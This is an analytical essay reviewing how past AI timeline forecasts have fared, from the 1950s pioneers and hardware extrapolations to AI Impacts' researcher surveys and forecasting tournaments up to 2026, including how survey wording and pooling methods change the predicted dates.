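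The sceptics therefore predicted well what existing methods would achieve in ten or twenty years, but badly what computers could ever do. Their record helps little in predicting when a capability will arrive, because a sound criticism of today's methods doesn't indicate when someone will invent better ones.

### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades, in part because they had learned from the earlier failures. He therefore thinks it is only partly true that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, which is a common argument against predictions of AGI.

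The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. In 1984, near the height of the boom, AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues against promising too much.

Computer scientists were divided even in the early years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022 without such machines, so the largest group was right. The median answer of 50 years was longer than in most later surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, although respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50.

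AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies AI forecasts, looked at the six earliest entries in a collection of published AI predictions. All six had lead times below the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time (one half to the sixth power). That calculation treats the six as independent, which they probably weren't in such a small field, but the result is still decent evidence that the first published forecasts were unusually optimistic.

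Most early AI papers contain no dated forecasts. Muehlhauser suggests that the researchers who wrote them may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and had less reason to write about their views, but nobody knows. It is fair to conclude that several leading figures were badly wrong, but much less clear that the whole field was.

### How forecasters turned hardware growth into dates

The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals published between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

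The method has three steps. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs (B), finds the speed of a current computer at some price (C), and assumes that speed at that price doubles every d years. The brain-sized computer then arrives after

d × log₂(B / C) years.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared the work done by the retina with that of computer vision programs, then scaled up the result to estimate that the whole brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

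The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's computing power, so even a large error in that estimate changes the date relatively little. If Moravec's estimate was a thousand times too low, computers would need about ten more doublings, which at two years each would delay the date by only 20 years. This is the method's best feature, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously.

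In a 1993 essay, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, based largely on the steady growth in computing power. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2019. He allowed more time for software, and expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He also assumed that the growth of computing would keep speeding up.

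The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early, when Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion operations per second in 2002, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind," progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight," which requires new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind, but a forecast based on hardware works only if AI needs nothing else, and forecasters often didn't show that hardware was enough. The paper's example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve such problems.

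Their objection is right, but the hardware forecasters were also right that computing power would be necessary. Simple neural networks existed in the 1950s, and it took far faster computers to make large ones useful. The forecasters had no good way to estimate how long the other advances needed would take.

### Why Kurzweil's grades differ so much

Kurzweil has made enough shorter-range predictions to have something like a track record, but assessments of it differ widely. He has claimed to be 86% right, based on a count of 147 predictions that rated 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct," meaning off by a year or two. A stricter grader checked a Wikipedia list that supporters had cited for the 86% figure and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

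Some of the gap comes from how strictly graders apply the deadline. Counting the 12 predictions that were a year or two off as wrong lowers Kurzweil's own figure to 78%. The rest must come from other choices, such as how literally to read a prediction and whether a technology must be in wide use or merely exist. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software existed by then, but most people were still typing. A grader could mark the prediction right because he foresaw the technology, even though it was wrong about "most text".

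He also wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy kept rising in most of the world, but only by a fraction of a year annually. He was right about the direction but wrong about the size of the increase, which anyone using the forecast to make plans would have needed.

Simon and Newell's score also depends on the grading rules. They get zero out of four if the deadline counts. If it doesn't, they get two, or three if the grader judges their music prediction leniently. A futurist's percentage score means little unless the grader also publishes the rules and the mark for each prediction.

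The strict rules are more useful for long-range forecasting, because the question is whether Kurzweil can predict when things will happen. His record under those rules gives little reason to trust the 2029 date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala assessed predictions using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

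The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. This was false, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. The second is that AI is always about 20 years away, and they found some support for it. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert.

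Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs, and also like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison between experts and amateurs was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, which had "expert authority" as one of its options. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

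Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field. The medians in the last column come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which used an edited version of the same data.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
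| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The "20 years away" pattern is strong among AGI researchers and futurists, weaker among other AI researchers, and absent in the other groups. People who choose to work on AGI probably already expected it soon, so their optimism doesn't necessarily come from what they know. But if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, their predictions and the futurists' will have been the closest.

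The sample is also skewed. People who publish predictions tend to expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys, as AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* points out. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions he examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had already passed had failed. The forecasters who might turn out to be right had all chosen later dates, and nobody could score them yet. This is the reverse of the early-resolution bias that Lehmann described, and it makes AI forecasters as a group look more overoptimistic than they may have been. The 15 failures are little evidence about whether someone who predicted 2035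 will be wrong.

### Shane Legg's forecast as a test case

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has one of the longest-running forecasts that could still come true. He says the date by which he expects roughly human-level AI has stayed about the same since 1999. In 2009 he expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036, according to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). At the end of 2011 he said his forecast was unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In November 2026 he gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

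Legg's forecast has changed in two ways, although it looks steady. The less important change is in how late he thought AI might arrive. In 2009, he gave only about a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2036. In an interview about two years later, he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

The bigger change is in what he was forecasting. The interviewer had asked about "human-level machine intelligence," and Legg called "human level" a rather vague term because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He now separates two milestones. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50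 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

His early statements don't make clear whether he meant something like minimal AGI or full AGI. If he meant minimal AGI, his predicted date has hardly changed. If he meant full AGI, it has moved later, to the early 2030s, which would still be a small change for a forecast that old.

Even if Legg's definition had stayed the same, keeping the same date would mean he had become more confident. He described his 2011 forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. Measured from the end of 2011, its midpoint falls around the end of 2026. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, the distribution would give it only about a 14% chance of arriving in 2027. Legg's 65% is more than four times as high. He must have seen a lot of encouraging evidence since 2011 or be forecasting something easier now, and probably both.

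Two of his intermediate predictions can now be checked. Both were a few years too early, a small error compared with those in the predictions from 1957. In 2009 he expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no machine in the official supercomputer rankings reached that speed until 2022. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play games and control a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

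## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and how the answers have held up

Legg chose to publish his forecast, and people who do that tend to expect AI sooner than their colleagues do. Surveys also include researchers who would never have offered a date unprompted. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions stay nearly the same each time, so the results show how opinion in the field has changed. AI has now reached some of the milestones covered in the survey.

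### Who answered and what they expected

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 21% of them answered in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four more conferences and journals, which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents but doesn't seem to have changed the answers much.

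| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that the expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 37. The 2022 date was 2059 until AI Impacts cleaned up the data. Over the next year, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier and the wait fell to 24 years.

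That jump took opinion back to where an earlier group of experts had been. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a poll first reported in 2014, found a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom asked different people a different question, so the comparison is loose, but expert forecasts haven't moved steadily earlier over time.

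The 13-year jump is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2023 survey, which repeated 32 narrower tasks from the 2022 survey, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Researchers already expected AI to do most of them within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers' optimism about AI in general seems to have grown much more than their optimism about specific tasks.

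*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and released in September 2026. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." One of the survey's forecasts, about mathematics, failed in the month of its release.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Grace and colleagues pool the answers by averaging the curves they fit to each respondent's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's chance that the milestone arrives by year t, the pooled forecast is

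F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023, n was 1,714.

A few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, which distort a simple average. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how far the results depend on analysis choices like this one, and found an average wait of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of full automation.

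The pooled result barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses at least one of the three points, sometimes badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

The method of combining the curves strongly affects the forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. A confident minority raises the average in the early years, and people who expect AI to take centuries lower it in the later ones. Adamczewski used medians. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, since both are about when machines will be able to do all human work.

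| Milestone | How the answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

So the date can move from 2047 to 2073 even if every answer stays the same. Adamczewski used the median, but says he has very low confidence that it is better than the average. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1%. He couldn't use this method because many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such value would determine the result.

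His other recommendation is easier to accept. He would drop the single date and report that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, along with how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The respondents seem to have underestimated this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much their views on HLMI differed from those of a typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

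### How the wording changes the answer

Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked to name years, and the other half were given time periods and asked for probabilities. If people had settled views, the two groups' answers would roughly agree.

Researchers' predictions of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive depended on how the question was worded. In the group that named years, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the group that gave probabilities, the median for 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The pooled curves show a similar gap, reaching 50% after 17 years in the first group (about 2040) and 34 years in the second (about 2057). The widely cited 2047 forecast combines the two. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight them equally.

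The gap also appears on narrower questions. The median respondent asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. One possible reason is that people who see a list of periods running up to 40 or 50 years assume such long waits are reasonable.

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the even larger gap, 69 years, between HLMI and full automation of labor. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question on full automation came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate may make the automation of every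 job seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies would replace their workers, although the question was only about when machines would be able to do the work.

Opinion on full automation was also polarized. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put its probability by 2080 and by 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so the average describes almost nobody's view. Newspapers and other readers have mostly quoted only the HLMI figure, which makes researchers sound more united and more optimistic than they were.

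### How the milestone forecasts have scored

In 2023 Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts for the 32 narrow milestones and compared them with the answers to the same questions in 2022. The table shows the 11 milestones he listed as reached, plus one from mathematics that AI has reached since. A plus sign means AI reached the milestone before the forecast date.

| Milestone | Year reached | 2016 forecast | Error in years | 2022 forecast | Error in years |
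|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 2027 | +8 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | −0.5 | 2025 | +4 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | +5 | 2025 | +4 |
| Turn a video into a 3D model | 2021 | 2026 | +5 | 2027 | +6 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2022 | 2026 | +4 | 2027 | +5 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | −1 | 2027 | +5 |
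| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | −1 | 2026.5 | +4.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | +4 | 2027 | +5 |
| Give good answers to questions with no right answer | 2022 | 2026 | +4 | 2032 | +10 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | +4 | 2031 | +9 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 2025 | +2 |
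| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | By 2026 | 2066 | +40 | 2037 | +11 |

In 2023, the forecasts from 2016 looked very accurate. AI had reached six milestones earlier than predicted, and about as many were late, including folding laundry, winning at StarCraft and beating the best human players of Angry Birds. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the experts' 90% range.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Respondents expected AI to play championship poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. They expected AI to sort objects and write simple Python in three years, but it had done both the year before. Some may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already happened. But as Alexander points out, ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones. Respondents had put those five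 between four and ten years away, so their forecasts were no better for milestones that AI hadn't yet reached.

All the errors in the 2022 column are positive, but Lehmann's early-resolution bias would produce that anyway, since none of the forecast dates had arrived when Alexander graded them. A fairer test uses the experts' own ranges. By Alexander's count, eight of the 32 milestones arrived when the experts had given them less than a 10% chance, while well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because three of the eight or so had happened before the survey and five came from a single product. It still suggests that researchers expected progress to be slower than it was.

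AI researchers forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suspects this is because people choose a number of years that sounds right, whatever the year of the survey. They put an easy task a few years away, a harder one five or ten, and a very hard one fifty. His tables support this, since 15 of the 32 median dates from 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 16 of those from 2022 were exactly five years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical date moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if people kept to fixed dates and the six expected if they always gave the same number of years. If people did answer as Alexander suspects, the 2016 group was partly lucky that progress happened to match its round numbers.

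The experts also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that experts expected AI to master soonest and the ones it mastered. Both surveys had Angry Birds as the first task AI would master, or close to it. But the 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if a top lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to." No top lab may have cared enough about Angry Birds to try, so the fact that AI hasn't mastered it isn't strong evidence that the experts were wrong.

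Alexander's grades are now three years old. By the end of 2026, the dates forecast in 2016 will have passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, so a new grading after that can avoid most of the early-resolution bias.

### The mathematics forecasts

Researchers consistently placed mathematics among the last things AI would master. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard American contest for undergraduates, in 2051. The 2023 survey added a question about "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. The pooled answer was 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks and ten years longer than for installing the wiring in a new house.

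The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, then 30 years away, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The date had apparently moved a few years later during a year in which the models improved, though some of the change could come from how the two figures were calculated.

The wait lasted 21 months, until September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as experts on the subject. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution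 of prime numbers, was solved in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among several long-standing problems resolved with substantial help from AI, along with two versions of the Navier-Stokes problem, with and without an outside force on the fluid.

The median was therefore 28 years too late, on a forecast with a lead time of 30. A median leaves room for early arrival, so it's worth asking how surprised the typical respondent should have been. If the chance was the same every year and added up to 50% after 30 years, the chance within 21 months was

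1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4%.

A 4% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The real respondents probably expected the chance to rise over time, which would make their figure for 2026 even lower.

The researchers' forecasts for publishable theorems, made in other years, were also decades or at least a decade too late, so the problem is probably with how they thought about mathematics. Other forecasters did somewhat better, but not well. Sarma and colleagues report that on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. Todd, who had published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict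 it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his mistake to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many respondents may have expected the same. Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a similar line between grind and insight, and they classed the Riemann hypothesis as insight. Running ten thousand agents for 88 hours looks a lot like grind. If enough grind can produce insight in mathematics, forecasts that rely on the difference between them will underestimate how fast AI progresses there.

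The 28-year error may not apply to the other long forecasts in the surveys, because mathematics has advantages that a task like wiring a house lacks. A computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train a system on mathematics and to discard bad attempts. The error is better evidence that researchers don't know which skills are far off. When asked in 2023 which occupations AI would automate last, they chose the category "Computer and Mathematical" most often.

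The speed of the change also surprised mathematicians. A week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between their field and the technology industry (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

### How much weight the surveys deserve

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting. Many had spent their careers on something narrow, such as computer vision, and before the survey may never have thought about when machines would do every job. Some seem to have misread the questions. Asked in 2023 how much slower progress would have been with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, suspiciously many answered that progress would have been just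 as fast or would not have happened at all.

Low response rates are a more common complaint. About four in five of the researchers contacted in 2016 and 2022 didn't reply, and Sarma and colleagues note that people who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to answer. That could well be true, but it can't explain the errors in the mathematics forecasts or the 2022 milestones, because there the respondents weren't optimistic enough.

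The surveys are much better at showing how opinion changes than at dating HLMI. The forecast date depends on how the question is worded, but the shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 doesn't. Even respondents given the wording that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years. Only 45 of the about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in the first survey, so these are changes in the field's average view and don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

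A large shift in a single year also suggests that the earlier answers were unreliable. Researchers who understood in 2022 where language models were heading wouldn't have changed their forecasts much after ChatGPT's release. For the same reason, the 2047 date is best read as a record of what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023. It will be a long time before anyone can judge its accuracy. The pooled forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so if it hasn't arrived by then, that will tell us little about whether the forecast was good.

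## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels since 2021

The surveys mostly covered milestones that could be decades away. Since 2021, participants in several tournaments and panels have also forecast numbers that can be checked within a few years, such as next year's best score on a benchmark. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with the outcomes, which shows which groups underestimated or overestimated AI progress, though only up to about four years ahead.

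### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
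| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, at least two of the four results would have fallen outside them only about 5% of the time. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, but it nearly reached that level after one year.

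The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of their error. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without those limits. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by 2026. The size of the miss was also partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed.

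Forecasts for the following June went better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his predictions alongside those of other groups. He had given a 59% chance that the MATH score would exceed the actual result of 69.6%, and a 34% chance that the MMLU score would exceed its actual result. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was at one point 72.5%, while GPT-4 reached 86%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already score about 74%.

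So some people could forecast these scores a year ahead, and it helped to know what existing models could do. Steinhardt also got most of the causes right, although he forgot that larger models would train on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions correlated with particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI.

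| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Year of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. Their first forecasts on MATH were even lower. Steinhardt found that they gave only a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024, a level AI passed in 2023. They raised their forecasts after Google's Minerva model scored about 50% in July 2022, while the tournament was still running.

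Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage over the superforecasters. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may expect their own field to advance quickly, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. If so, their better AI scores are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

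The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It did not beat extending the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change. However, most of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, and many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules. The results therefore don't show that trend lines forecast AI better than people do.

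The tournament also didn't show whose long-range views to trust. The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of extinction and other risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, an online publication, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 who answered were much more optimistic about AI's capabilities than most forecasters. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. About three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

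The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
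| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are impressive, especially for FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. But the respondents had some help, because OpenAI had just announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organizers added its scores a few weeks after the survey opened.

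The forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people with little training, but OpenAI did raise the rating. Forecasters did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, giving 60% and 65% chances that OpenAI would raise those ratings, which it also did. The median forecasts on the three risk questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each.

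The forecasters were most wrong about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have taken the correct starting figure to about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

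The forecasters did not overlook AI's effects in general. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Together with the tournament's results, this suggests that comparing one-year forecasting records mostly can't settle disagreements about the distant future. People may expect similar scores next year but disagree about what they would mean. Someone can expect AI to saturate every benchmark soon and still think it is decades away from doing most jobs. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose forecasts for AGI are early, and Ege Erdil,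 who has argued that it is decades away.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has been answering questions about AI since June 2025. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

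In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds a lot since 2022, when they were much more doubtful about AI than experts were. Their poor scores in the 2022 tournament are therefore not a good reason to move their current dates earlier.

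The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. In its first months, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The AI Digest's readers, who had less impressive credentials, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right.

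The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 14% forecast for 2026 meant about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems. The panel was too pessimistic by either score, though percentages on such a small test can exaggerate the error.

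This group also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

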